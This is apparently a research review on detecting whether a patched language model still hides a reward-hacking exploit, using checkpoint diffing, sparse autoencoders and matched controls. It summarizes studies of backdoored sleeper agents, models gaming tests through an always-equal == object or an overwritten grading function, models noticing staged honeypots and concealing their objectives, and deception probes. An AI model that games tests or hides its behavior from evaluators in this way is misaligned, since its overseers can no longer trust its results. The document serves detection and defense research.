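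| Hidden behavior | Outputs | Activations | Weights | Weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 789 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 3 | 2,118 |
| Whales, marker string | 1 → 8,582 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, classical music | 1 → 274 | 61 → 2,012 | 4 → 3 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 116 → 31,740 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 20 → 1 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 895 → 382 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 7 → 4 | 44 |
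| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 16,100 → 4,225 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 1 → 3 | 2 |

On the standard models, comparing outputs on general text often worked. The comparison ranked the right word first or second for three of the five backdoors, even though none of those models showed its hidden behavior on more than 2 percent of prompts without the trigger. If every gated behavior were detectable this way, a developer would have little need to design inputs that elicit it.

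The variants show that the trace is a side effect and not part of the backdoor. Removing it pushed "hate" far down the rankings in both comparisons on general text, but only from 2nd to 3rd in the weight comparison. The weight comparison ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases across the standard models and variants. Some of this precision came from the J++-lens, but even with the cruder logit lens, the target never ranked below 62nd. The weight comparison is still not foolproof, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to combine it with the others.

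A normal patch isn't designed to hide anything, but an exploit might still leave no trace for ordinary reasons, such as a varied training set or a narrow gate. The standard models are therefore not necessarily the better guide to normal patches.

### The exception, and what the controls revealed

Neither comparison on general text found the harmful-compliance backdoor even in its standard form, so there was no detection for the variant to prevent. This backdoor adds no characteristic word, because the content of a harmful answer depends on the request. It removes the refusal, so the researchers scored the comparisons by how highly they ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The best of these words ranked 895th in the output comparison of the fully trained model and 16,100th for the LoRA version. Both ranks improved in the variants, but not enough to help an auditor.

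An exploit may resemble this model more than the ones about whales. The always-equal trick is recognizable because the code has to redefine ==. But the disposition behind it, to satisfy the tests without solving the problem, isn't tied to any particular word and could produce quite different code elsewhere. A search for telltale words would be more likely to find one particular trick than the general disposition.

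The weight comparison ranked a refusal word 7th in the fully trained model and 1st in the LoRA version, but the controls show that these ranks are only partial evidence that it solves this problem. The LoRA control always refused, with or without the rare word, and the weight comparison still ranked a refusal word 2nd. It had detected that fine-tuning affected refusal, which was also true of the control. The fully trained pair showed a small gap, with a refusal word ranked 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control. The output comparison ranked a refusal word 5th for the fully trained control but 895th for the model with the backdoor. For the other four backdoors, no method ranked the target high in the control, so those results do reflect the hidden behavior.

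A patch could easily cause the same false alarm. Its training data is full of unit tests and honest solutions to problems that invite cheating, so words about tests might well appear at the top of a weight comparison whether or not any exploit survives. The matching control would be the never-hacked checkpoint after the same patch training. If the control's weight change looks the same as the patched model's, the words come from the patch data.

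Petrowitsch and colleagues also used the weights to look for triggers. They found the input patterns to which fine-tuning had most increased the sensitivity of the matrices that read from the residual stream. They then put every vocabulary entry, one at a time, into a short fixed prompt and measured how closely the resulting activation matched those patterns. The rare word ranked 1st in both harmful-compliance models, "Musk" ranked 1st in its model, and a musical word ranked 2nd in the classical-music model. In the other two models, the trigger ranked 811th and 112th, behind words for the hidden behavior, such as "hate" and "whale".

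For a patched model, this could suggest which cues the gate depends on, and so which cue to change in a counterfactual context. But the triggers ranked about as high in the control models as in the backdoored ones. The method shows which cues the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, and a model patched on contest problems would learn to detect contests whether the patch gated the exploit or erased it.

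These results come from one model at one size, with one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few ranks mean little. The triggered examples also made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data. If they were a small part of a large training run, the strongest directions in the weights would mostly reflect the other training data, and nobody has tested how quickly the method would fail. The score also relies on a target word that the researchers chose in advance. A real auditor would have to recognize the important word in a list that might also include words like "the" and "for".

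### Training a model to describe its own changes

Word lists are hard to interpret, and a plain description would be easier to use. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning.

The researchers created 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a favorite topic hidden behind a trigger. One version worked basketball into its answers only if the prompt began with a code whose first three digits were 432. The researchers then trained a single LoRA add-on on 4,660 of these versions to make each one name its hidden topic when asked what it had been trained on, even though the question did not contain the trigger.

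The answers for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic on the 100 versions held out of this training. Asking the model directly without the add-on scored 1.21, and having another model guess the topic from its responses to 20 general questions scored 1.38. The add-on still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, a type of trigger that was not in its training. This is strong evidence that a model's weights can reveal a triggered behavior without the trigger being present.

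The researchers then trained add-ons to report the trigger instead of the topic. On each of five models, the add-on got the three digits right in 0 of 100 cases. Guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, so these results look no better than chance. Goel and colleagues suggest, partly as speculation, that working backwards from a learned detector to its trigger may be inherently harder than naming the behavior it controls. Three random digits are also an especially hard target because they have no connection to the behavior. A patch's gate would probably depend on a more meaningful cue, such as the format of a programming contest.

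The other weakness, which is more serious for a developer checking for exploits, is that each add-on seems to work only for the kind of change it was trained on. An add-on trained to name hidden topics scored only 1.25 when the researchers used it to summarize what a model had learned from news stories, and the add-on for news scored 1.22 on hidden topics. To build an add-on for exploits, a developer would need a large collection of models with known exploits behind known gates, and the add-on might still fail on an unfamiliar kind of exploit.

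### What cancels when both checkpoints have the exploit

These successes, like the ones Delta-Crosscoder had without the fine-tuning data, come from comparing a model that lacks the hidden behavior with a model that has it. For a patched reward hacker, the weights make the difference clear. Let E be the change in the weights while the model learned the exploit, and P the change during the patch:

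post-patch − never-hacked = E + P

post-patch − pre-patch = P

The first comparison includes E, so the methods that found whales might find the exploit. In the second, E cancels completely, so reading P would reveal only what the patch taught the model to notice and do. That might produce words such as "contest" and "solve", but nothing to show that the exploit was still there.

The comparisons of activations and outputs have the same problem, and logit diff amplification has little difference to amplify where the gate is open. On tasks the patch covered, a researcher could reverse the subtraction and amplify whatever the pre-patch checkpoint does more than the patched one. That would probably bring out the cheating, but it would only confirm what the patch suppressed.

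With all three checkpoints, a developer could also compare the two weight changes with each other:

overlap = (E·P) / (E·E)

Here E·P means multiplying each weight's two changes and adding the results. The overlap would be −1 if the patch exactly reversed the earlier training and about 0 if it changed the weights in an unrelated way. None of these studies tried this calculation, and it could rarely settle the question. A clearly negative overlap would suggest that the patch undid some of the earlier training, but an overlap near 0 would be ambiguous, because most of E may reflect ordinary programming skill, and a patch can disable an exploit by changing weights that had no part in learning it.

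Zhong and Raghunathan also studied models fine-tuned to forget something. This is closer to comparing checkpoints before and after a patch, because the original model has the knowledge and the fine-tuned one appears not to. They used the strongest directions in the weight change to detect the supposedly forgotten material. This flagged 91 percent of answers to questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95 percent of answers to harmful requests in another, but only 36 percent of answers about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a third. Comparing the weights had revealed the mechanism of forgetting, much as comparing checkpoints would reveal a patch's gate.

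The researchers also modified activations along these directions while the models ran. In the third model, this restored about 77 percent of the original performance on the biology test and 39 percent on the cybersecurity test. The knowledge was still in the model, suppressed in a way that changes along a few directions could undo. The Harry Potter model was the most resistant, and the researchers think its fine-tuning may have edited the knowledge more deeply.

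A developer could try the same with a patch by finding the strongest directions in P and removing them from the post-patch model's activations. Subtracting P from the weights instead would only recreate the pre-patch checkpoint, which proves nothing. Removing the directions should not bring the exploit back if the patch erased it, but could if the patch added a separate signal that suppresses it. However, a patch might also work by writing the exploit's own direction with the opposite sign. Removing that direction would then remove both the exploit and the signal that cancels it, so the model would stay honest even though the exploit had survived.

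The developer can find the directions without any inputs, but to see whether the cheating comes back, she has to run the modified model on tasks where cheating is possible.

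## Which inputs should the checkpoints be compared on?

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares two checkpoints on eight datasets, and the results depended heavily on the dataset. One checkpoint came from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the other was the finished model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and ranked its features by how much their average activation had risen between the checkpoints. Very little changed on documents like those from pretraining. A lot changed on generic chat questions, but the top features mostly represented chat formatting, such as the colon after a speaker's label. On one set of "honeypots", staged scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, the feature that rose most represented fake or suspicious content. Training had strengthened the model's representation of such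 scenarios as artificial, which the comparisons on documents and chat questions did not reveal.

Anthropic used the documents and chat questions mainly as controls. A check for a surviving exploit also needs controls, but they should match the test inputs more closely. A chat question differs from a honeypot in length, subject and format, so any of these could explain a difference in results. The best control is the honeypot task itself with only the opportunity to cheat removed.

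| Kind of input | Example for the always-equal trick | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit-eliciting input | A contest problem whose pytest file compares results using == and contains one wrong expected value | The same problem, with a notice that the checker converts results to text before comparing them |
| Counterfactual context | The same problem and wrong value, with the tests in a plain script | The plain script with the same notice |
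| Off-distribution probe | A repair to a company's Ruby program, made by an agent that can run the tests | The same repair with the same notice |

### Inputs that offer the exploit

A convenient way to elicit an exploit is to use tasks that honest work cannot pass. ImpossibleBench creates them by altering the tests of existing coding benchmarks. Its "one-off" version changes the expected value in a single test, so a function that should return 55 has to return 56 to pass. Its "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different expected value. For the software-engineering tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the original benchmark's solution and on an empty change, and discarded every task that either one passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off tasks and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. If a task is truly impossible, every pass is a cheat,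 so cheating can be detected without reading the code.

The unaltered tasks may be poor controls because they remove the need to cheat but leave the opportunity. An always-equal object passes a correct test as easily as a wrong one. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite run_tests(), the function that graded its answers. The trained model hacked 79 percent of the time in evaluation. In another 14 percent of cases, it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the function. If the exploit feature fires in cases like these, it could fire at nearly full strength on a control that leaves the loophole open.

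How to close the loophole depends on the exploit. Zhong and colleagues found that making the test files read-only stops a model from editing them but not from redefining == to always return true. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered honest performance, so a control with hidden tests also makes the task harder. For the == exploit, keeping the tests visible and telling the model that the checker compares text is better. Otherwise, the model might try the exploit even though it can't work.

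Contradictory tests also have a weakness, because a feature that rises on them may represent confusion about whether to follow the instructions or the tests. *Steering RL Training* avoids wrong tests for this reason, and in its environment a correct answer always earns the reward. Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack only 0.09 percent of the time before training, which suggests that it learned the behavior and was not just misreading the prompt. A researcher can use both kinds of task and put more trust in a feature that rises on both.

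A model doesn't always cheat when it has the opportunity. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off tasks from multi-file software projects but on only 2.9 percent of those from single-file contest problems. The researcher should therefore run the pre-patch checkpoint first and keep the inputs on which it often cheats. She should select them by behavior rather than by the feature's activation, because if she chose the inputs with the highest pre-patch activations, some drop afterwards would be almost inevitable.

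Inputs that look staged can also keep an exploit from appearing. On 100 honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and its output mentioned that it might be in a test over 80 percent of the time. Anthropic then suppressed directions in the model's activations associated with recognizing tests. Suppressing the most effective directions raised misbehavior to 8 or 9 percent, while suppressing random features caused none. A patched coding model might likewise treat a task with an obviously wrong test as staged and not use the exploit, so tasks adapted from real projects are probably better than invented ones.

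### Changing one cue

*Steering RL Training* tested a model with a changed cue. The training prompts always named the grading function run_tests(), but the evaluation prompts used names from a list of ten alternatives, such as verify_answer. The model still hacked 79 percent of the time, so it had learned more than a habit tied to one name. Nobody had patched this model, but the same substitution would show whether a patch had stopped the hacking only for the original name.

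A rule stated in the prompt is another cue that is easy to change. Zhong and colleagues gave models the same conflicting contest problems with four different prompts, all of which forbade editing the tests. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent under the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. Scores on the unaltered problems did not differ significantly between prompts, so the choice of prompt changed how often the models cheated without noticeably changing their ability to program.

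Those drops also happened without a patch. If a researcher adds a strict rule and the post-patch checkpoint stays honest, the rule alone may be the reason, and the pre-patch checkpoint might have stayed honest too. She therefore has to run both checkpoints in every counterfactual context, and each context needs its own control. For example, if she replaces the pytest file with a plain script, she also needs a version of that script on which the trick doesn't work. Otherwise she can't separate the effect of the new format from the effect of the opportunity to cheat.

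Changing one cue at a time can fail when any of several cues closes the gate. Suppose the patch closes it whenever the prompt contains either pytest or the wording of a contest. Replacing only one leaves the other in place, so the feature stays inactive in both tests and the exploit appears to be gone. Changing every suspected cue at once is a safer first test. If the feature activates, the researcher can then restore one cue at a time to see which of them closes the gate. With five suspected cues, this takes six versions of each task, while testing every combination would take 32.

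The patch's training data is the obvious place to look for suspected cues. The data the model learned the exploit from is also useful, because Dubiński and colleagues brought misbehavior back with prompts that resembled the original bad examples.

### Probes far from the patch

An off-distribution probe changes many things at once, such as the programming language or the whole form of the task, but it has to leave the exploit possible. Ruby lets a program redefine ==, so the always-equal trick can work there. A JavaScript task that used strict comparison (===) would be a control, because programs can't redefine that operator.

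An agentic task can keep the opportunity to cheat that a chat question offers and add others. An agent that can edit the test file doesn't need an always-equal object. On the conflicting software-engineering tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did over 79 percent of their cheating by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. If the always-equal feature doesn't activate in an agent, the model may have found an easier way to cheat. Making the tests read-only would rule out that explanation.

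Features can be informative even on inputs very different from the training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in areas such as health and car maintenance. They compared each fine-tuned model with the original on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers. Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, they ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen after fine-tuning. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it.

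The latent with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partly replicated the result by comparing versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of prompts.

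The toxic persona latent also rose in a model that Wang and colleagues had trained to hack rewards on coding tasks, although this model gave no misaligned answers on their main test. A feature comparison can therefore detect a change before it appears in the model's behavior. But the latent represents a general persona, not a particular exploit, and a comparison on general questions might miss a narrowly gated exploit.

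The same study also tested something similar to a patch. The researchers took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 training steps, misaligned answers to the 44 general questions had fallen to 0.1 percent with the secure code and 0.5 percent with the health advice. But at the end of retraining, the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the model given secure code, a difference that the general questions alone could not have shown. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining on another subject may mainly stop the misbehavior from spreading, while retraining on the original subject does more to reverse it.

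They also compared the models on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and three related latents for sarcasm still ranked among the top 100, so finding candidates did not require inputs designed to elicit misalignment, although testing whether those candidates caused the misalignment did require them.

### Giving both checkpoints the same text

Recording each checkpoint's activations while it writes its own answer to the same prompt mixes up changes in the model with changes in the text. On a patched task, the pre-patch checkpoint might write a class that redefines ==, while the post-patch checkpoint might write an ordinary loop. Features that respond to redefined operators would then activate differently, even if the two checkpoints would react identically to the same code.

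The remedy is to give both checkpoints the same prompts and the same finished transcripts, word for word. Beigi and colleagues did this with their fixed set of programs, and Kassem and colleagues did it by running each model's answers through both models.

Comparing each checkpoint on its own code can be misleading. Suppose, hypothetically, that the feature averages 6.0 when the pre-patch checkpoint processes its own cheating code and 0.4 when the post-patch checkpoint processes its own honest code, a drop of 5.6. If the post-patch checkpoint averages 5.6 on the pre-patch checkpoint's code, then only 0.4 of the drop comes from the change in the model, and the other 5.2 comes from the change in the text.

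Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used identical text to study backdoors. They gave clean and backdoored versions of a model the same 100 prompts for each backdoor, with the trigger included, and calculated for each feature

shift = average of (activation in the backdoored model − activation in the clean model)

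In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that shifted most for at least two of three backdoors. The researchers then steered with these features on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature completely disabled a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. Another backdoor made the model misjudge whether a text was positive or negative, and adding a different feature produced this behavior 89 percent of the time on prompts without a trigger. The features worked less well on a backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly. As in the earlier backdoor studies, nobody had patched the models.

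Fixed text shows what a model represents while reading, but not what it would do. The recognition score that Beigi and colleagues used has the same limitation. A useful compromise is to record each checkpoint's representations at the last token of the prompt, where the text is still identical but the model is about to start its answer. In a separate run, the researcher can let each checkpoint write its own answer to measure how often it cheats.

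Anthropic's system card describes a similar precaution. For its synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured features only on the prompts. For the other misalignment tests, they also included the model's responses, and they acknowledge that these features might partly reflect the model's remarks about being tested.

Anthropic's more recent monitoring has relied on text from training. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and tracked features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. Such transcripts contain the opportunities for exploits that arise in training, which invented inputs rarely match. But the text changes as the model does, so a feature could become less active just because the model is writing different code. Running the old transcripts through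 the newer checkpoint would help show whether the drop comes from the different text or from a change in how the model processes the same text.

### Choosing the tokens

An exploit may occupy only a few lines of a long transcript. If the feature activates at 6.0 on the 40 tokens that define an always-equal object and at zero on the other 1,960, its average over the transcript is 0.12.

This kind of dilution can hide a real effect. In one analysis, a Llama model had been trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this when questioned. Across 3,573 pairs of replies, 43 features fired more strongly when the model concealed its objective than when it confessed. This difference vanished when the average covered the whole conversation instead of the reply alone. The analysis compared two kinds of reply, not two checkpoints, but averaging over irrelevant tokens would weaken either comparison.

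*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) leaves out system prompts because they are fixed instructions that do not reflect the model's behavior. The chat result in Anthropic's system card is a reason to leave out formatting tokens too, because they can dominate the ranking.

The comparison should include at least some of the prompt tokens, because the computation that leads to cheating may begin while the model processes the tests. The researcher can report the last prompt token, the answer tokens and the strongest single token separately. She should choose these measurements in advance, since searching for the position with the largest difference will usually turn up a difference by chance.

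### Subtracting the controls

With matched inputs and fixed text, the researcher can calculate how strongly the feature responds to the opportunity itself. For each checkpoint,

contrast = mean activation on eliciting inputs − mean activation on controls

She can then compare the contrasts in two ways:

difference-in-differences = post-patch contrast − pre-patch contrast

retention = post-patch contrast / pre-patch contrast

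The difference-in-differences is the change in the feature's response to an opportunity, minus any change that also affects the controls. Retention is the remaining response as a share of the original response.

In an invented example, the pre-patch checkpoint averages 6.0 on eliciting inputs in both the patched context and a counterfactual context, and 0.2 on controls. The post-patch checkpoint averages 0.3 on eliciting inputs in the patched context, 5.5 on those in the counterfactual context, and 0.2 on both sets of controls.

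| Context | Pre-patch contrast | Post-patch contrast | Difference-in-differences | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 6.0 − 0.2 = 5.8 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | −5.7 | 2% |
| Counterfactual | 6.0 − 0.2 = 5.8 | 5.5 − 0.2 = 5.3 | −0.5 | 91% |

The feature has almost disappeared from the patched context but is nearly unchanged elsewhere, as it would be behind an upstream gate. If the patch had erased the feature, retention would be close to zero in both rows. Combining equal numbers of inputs from the two contexts would give a retention of 47 percent, which would wrongly suggest that the patch had halved the exploit's strength everywhere.

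The controls matter when a patch shifts a feature on all inputs. If the patch raised this feature by 1.0 everywhere, its activation would be 1.3 in the patched context and 1.2 on the controls. Comparing 1.3 with the original 6.0 would suggest that 22 percent of the feature remained, but the contrast would still be 0.1 and the retention still 2 percent. The subtraction assumes that the patch adds the same amount to both kinds of input. If the patch had instead halved all activations, retention would fall even though the exploit had not specifically changed, so checking a few unrelated features also helps.

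Each context also needs its own pre-patch contrast. In a plain script, for example, the pre-patch checkpoint might average 3.0 and the post-patch checkpoint 2.8. With controls at 0.2, the contrast falls from 2.8 to 2.6, so retention is 2.6 / 2.8, or 93 percent. Dividing by the pytest contrast of 5.8 instead would give 45 percent and make a nearly intact exploit look badly damaged.

Running the checkpoints on the same fixed text makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose each group has 100 inputs and activations vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 2. If the checkpoints are run on different inputs, the standard error of the difference-in-differences is about 0.4, so a change of −0.5 could easily be noise. If they are run on the same inputs, variation between inputs largely cancels out. If the change from one checkpoint to the other has a standard deviation of 0.5 across inputs,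 the standard error falls to about 0.07, and −0.5 is a small but real decline.

Several studies remove unrelated changes in similar ways. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* compares models so that shifts caused merely by fine-tuning on a particular subject cancel out, and it prioritizes features that rank highly for several subjects. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers in the same fields as the bad advice, and the change in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the latent that fell most in misaligned models relative to control models seemed to represent the usual helpful assistant, and that adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1 percent.

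Mahmoud and colleagues calculate the shift as a single difference, without subtracting the change on prompts that have no trigger. A feature that fine-tuning raised on all prompts could therefore rank near the top. Their steering tests and their requirement that a feature recur across backdoors offer some protection against this.

### Adding the never-hacked checkpoint

A retention of 91 percent shows that the feature still responds to opportunities, but the response may not be specific to the exploit. An honest model might also react to a faulty test, perhaps because it notices the error. The never-hacked checkpoint provides this baseline:

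adjusted retention = (post-patch contrast − never-hacked contrast) / (pre-patch contrast − never-hacked contrast)

If the never-hacked checkpoint has a contrast of 0.7, adjusted retention in the counterfactual context is 4.6 / 5.1, or 90 percent, so nearly everything the exploit training added is still there. In the patched context it is −12 percent, so the feature responds less than in a model that never cheated. A negative value could mean that the patch suppressed the feature in that context instead of restoring the model's earlier state.

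If the never-hacked contrast were 5.0, exploit training would have added only 0.8 to the feature's response, and 0.3 of that would remain in the counterfactual context. The feature would instead mostly represent something that honest models also do, such as detecting a bad test. This could well happen, because Wu and Tang found almost the same shortcut direction in models that had learned to hack and models that had not.

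*Steering RL Training* includes a model trained on the same problems with the loophole closed, which hacked about 0 percent of the time in evaluation. Comparing it with the model that learned the exploit mostly isolates the effect of the loophole, because both were trained to program on the same problems. A copy saved before the exploit appeared is a worse baseline because it has had less training in programming.

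### Crossing model changes with data changes

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, applied a similar idea to the dictionary instead of the activations. They studied the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. They started with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and ordinary data, then fine-tuned it along two paths:

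- On the data-first path, it learned from the original model reading sleeper-agent data, then from the sleeper agent reading the same data.
- On the model-first path, it learned from the sleeper agent reading ordinary data, then from the sleeper agent reading sleeper-agent data.

Each latent keeps the same position in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction rotated at each step. The last step of the data-first path changes only the model, while the last step of the model-first path changes only the data. A latent that rotates sharply in both of these last steps depends on the new model and the new data together, which makes it a good candidate for the backdoor.

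Of the roughly 256,000 latents in the dictionary, 169 changed direction sharply in both steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7. Claude flagged 12 percent of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. One of them fired when the model's reasoning mentioned that the deployment tag was present. Adding this latent made the model write "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt.

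As a control, the researchers kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17 percent of the latents that turned sharply, more than before. But most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and adding them to the activations did not produce the behavior. The data alone had produced convincing false positives. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that its candidates need to be tested by steering.

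A later replication in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories also found that relevant latents were concentrated among those that turned sharply in both steps. But the two paths end with separate dictionaries, and a latent related to the backdoor in one was sometimes unrelated to it in the other.

A researcher using this method on a patched model would need to choose the starting checkpoint carefully. If she started with the pre-patch checkpoint and used counterfactual contexts as the new data, the latent for a gated exploit should not turn when the model changed. If she started with the never-hacked checkpoint instead, the latent should turn when she switched to the post-patch checkpoint, if the exploit had survived. She would still need the control from *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, because tasks full of faulty tests could move latents about testing even in a model that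 had never cheated.

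## What may be concluded when the feature fires, or stays silent?

Tasks full of faulty tests can activate features about testing even in a model that has never cheated. So if the always-equal feature fires equally in the pre-patch and post-patch checkpoints, the patch may have left the exploit intact, or the feature may only respond to text related to cheating. The researcher has to distinguish a disposition to cheat from an ability to recognize cheating, and can rarely do so from the activations alone.

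### Recognition or disposition

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* calls the capability it studies "dual-use". A model that understands what a test suite doesn't check can write code that passes the tests and does the task, or code that only passes the tests. A feature for this understanding could fire in both cases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature would fire 95 percent of the time if the disposition had survived and 80 percent of the time if only recognition had. A researcher who starts at even odds and sees the feature fire should raise her probability that the disposition survived only to

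0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54 percent

She learns more from an observation where the two explanations predict different results. The table gives predictions for the post-patch checkpoint, assuming she has found a counterfactual context in which the gate is open.

| Observation | If only recognition survived | If the disposition survived |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint reads another model's cheating code | Feature fires | Feature fires |
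| The checkpoint writes its own code | Honest code | Cheating |
| The researcher ablates the feature while it writes | Code stays honest | Cheating falls |
| She retrains it on the leaky tests | Cheating returns as fast as in an honest model that knows the exploits | Cheating returns faster |

The never-hacked checkpoint is the easiest control to run. If the feature fires just as strongly there, finding it after the patch is not evidence that the patch failed. If it does not fire there, exploit training added it, but the control can't show whether the feature represents knowledge of the exploit or a disposition to use it.

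Measuring the feature at the last token of the prompt helps a little, because there is no cheating yet for it to respond to. In a transcript that already contains an always-equal object, the feature may be responding to the object. The researcher can take tasks that all offer the exploit, sample many answers to each from the pre-patch checkpoint, and check whether the feature is stronger on the tasks where that checkpoint cheats more often. A feature that responds only to the opportunity to cheat should be about equally strong on all of them. The tasks need to be similarly difficult, because a model may cheat more on problems it can't solve, and the feature might then track difficulty.

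### Prompts that ask for the exploit

An eliciting prompt can create the behavior it is meant to reveal. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 100 ethical dilemmas. A monitor flagged at most 1 percent of the answers as deceptive when the instructions asked for correct answers, and between 64 and 100 percent when they asked for false ones, so the higher rates mostly measure how readily the models follow instructions. On another benchmark, the scenarios contained conflicting motives and pressures, but the instructions did not ask for falsehoods. The rates there were between 11 and 57 percent, and they are better evidence of how the models tend to behave.

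A prompt that explains the == trick and invites the model to use it has the same problem as the passage that switched cheating on in the number game, and it needs the same control, a model that never learned to cheat. Even if that model cheats less often than the post-patch checkpoint, the difference may reflect skill, because a model that has written many always-equal objects will be better at following the invitation. Inputs that make the exploit possible without mentioning it avoid this problem.

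Asad and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities performed substantially worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. A direction computed from a model that was told to cheat might likewise miss cheating that the model learned from its reward.

### Mislabeled features

A researcher may also be wrong about what a feature represents. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing deception probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) on text that was false or deceptive in form but involved no attempt to deceive. The model gave sarcastic answers, played a game of "wrong answers only", spoke as a medieval peasant, or translated a deceptive line it had been given. The probes often flagged these harmless cases, apparently because they responded to falsehood or to a villainous tone.

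*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes, more favorably, that such probes detect intent rather than particular content. Its training examples paired the same statement with an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive, and the kind of factual statement explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in the probes' performance. The two findings are compatible, because a probe can work equally well on statements about whales and statements about cities and still fail to distinguish lies from jokes.

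Equivalent checks are easy to write for the always-equal feature. A program that handles money may define == so that two amounts are equal when their values match, which is an honest reason to redefine the operator. A lecturer may ask for an always-equal object to show students how a wrong answer can pass a test, and a user may ask the model to translate one into Ruby. If the feature fires as strongly in these cases as when the model cheats, "redefined ==" or "faulty test" is a better label than "intends to cheat".

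Finding out whether a feature is too narrow requires the opposite check, on exploits that were not used to find it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* ran this check on its three directions, for judging correctness, predicting the tests' verdict and explaining the exploit. On kinds of exploit held out when the directions were computed, they ranked a highly rated answer above a lower-rated one 82, 86 and 81 percent of the time, respectively, only slightly less often than on new examples in general. The directions therefore detected more than the wording of one trick. But a good detector of cheating in general would also pass this check, so passing it does not establish whether a feature tracks a disposition to cheat.

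### Directions that rotate

The patch may have turned the feature's direction without weakening it. If the feature has a strength of 10 and its direction turns by an angle θ, a measurement along the old direction gives

reading = 10 × cos θ

If a feature keeps its strength of 10 but its direction rotates after the patch, its projection onto the old direction is 5 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. A researcher who computed the direction in the pre-patch checkpoint and kept it fixed would conclude that the intact feature had been halved or erased.

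The relative decoder norm doesn't reveal rotation, because it compares only the lengths of a latent's two decoder directions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two models with different architectures and found many latents that counted as shared by length even though their two directions had a cosine similarity near zero. Some pairs pointed in exactly opposite directions. Two checkpoints of the same model should be much closer than that, but the result shows that a latent can count as "shared" just because it helps reconstruct both models' activations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore records the angle between the two directions as well as their relative length, and sorts shared features into those that alignment training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected.

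A sparse autoencoder trained before the patch can exaggerate small changes in activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), raw activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 throughout fine-tuning. When the researchers passed the same activations through an existing sparse autoencoder, the similarity between the resulting lists of latents fell as low as 0.557. Thresholds are one likely reason. If a latent fires only above 2.0, a drop from 2.1 to 1.9 switches it off, although its value before the threshold has fallen by only about a tenth. A researcher should check this value before calling a latent silent.

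Different inputs can also make a direction appear to rotate. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) examined a model that handles text and images, using dictionaries trained on each kind of input. The text dictionary stayed closely aligned with the original language model's dictionary at every layer, while the image dictionary diverged in the early layers and realigned only deeper in the model. Pytest files and billing scripts differ far less than text and images, but a researcher who fits one direction on each should still expect some of the angle between them to come from the data. Apparent differences between models can also arise partly from how the dictionary was trained (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

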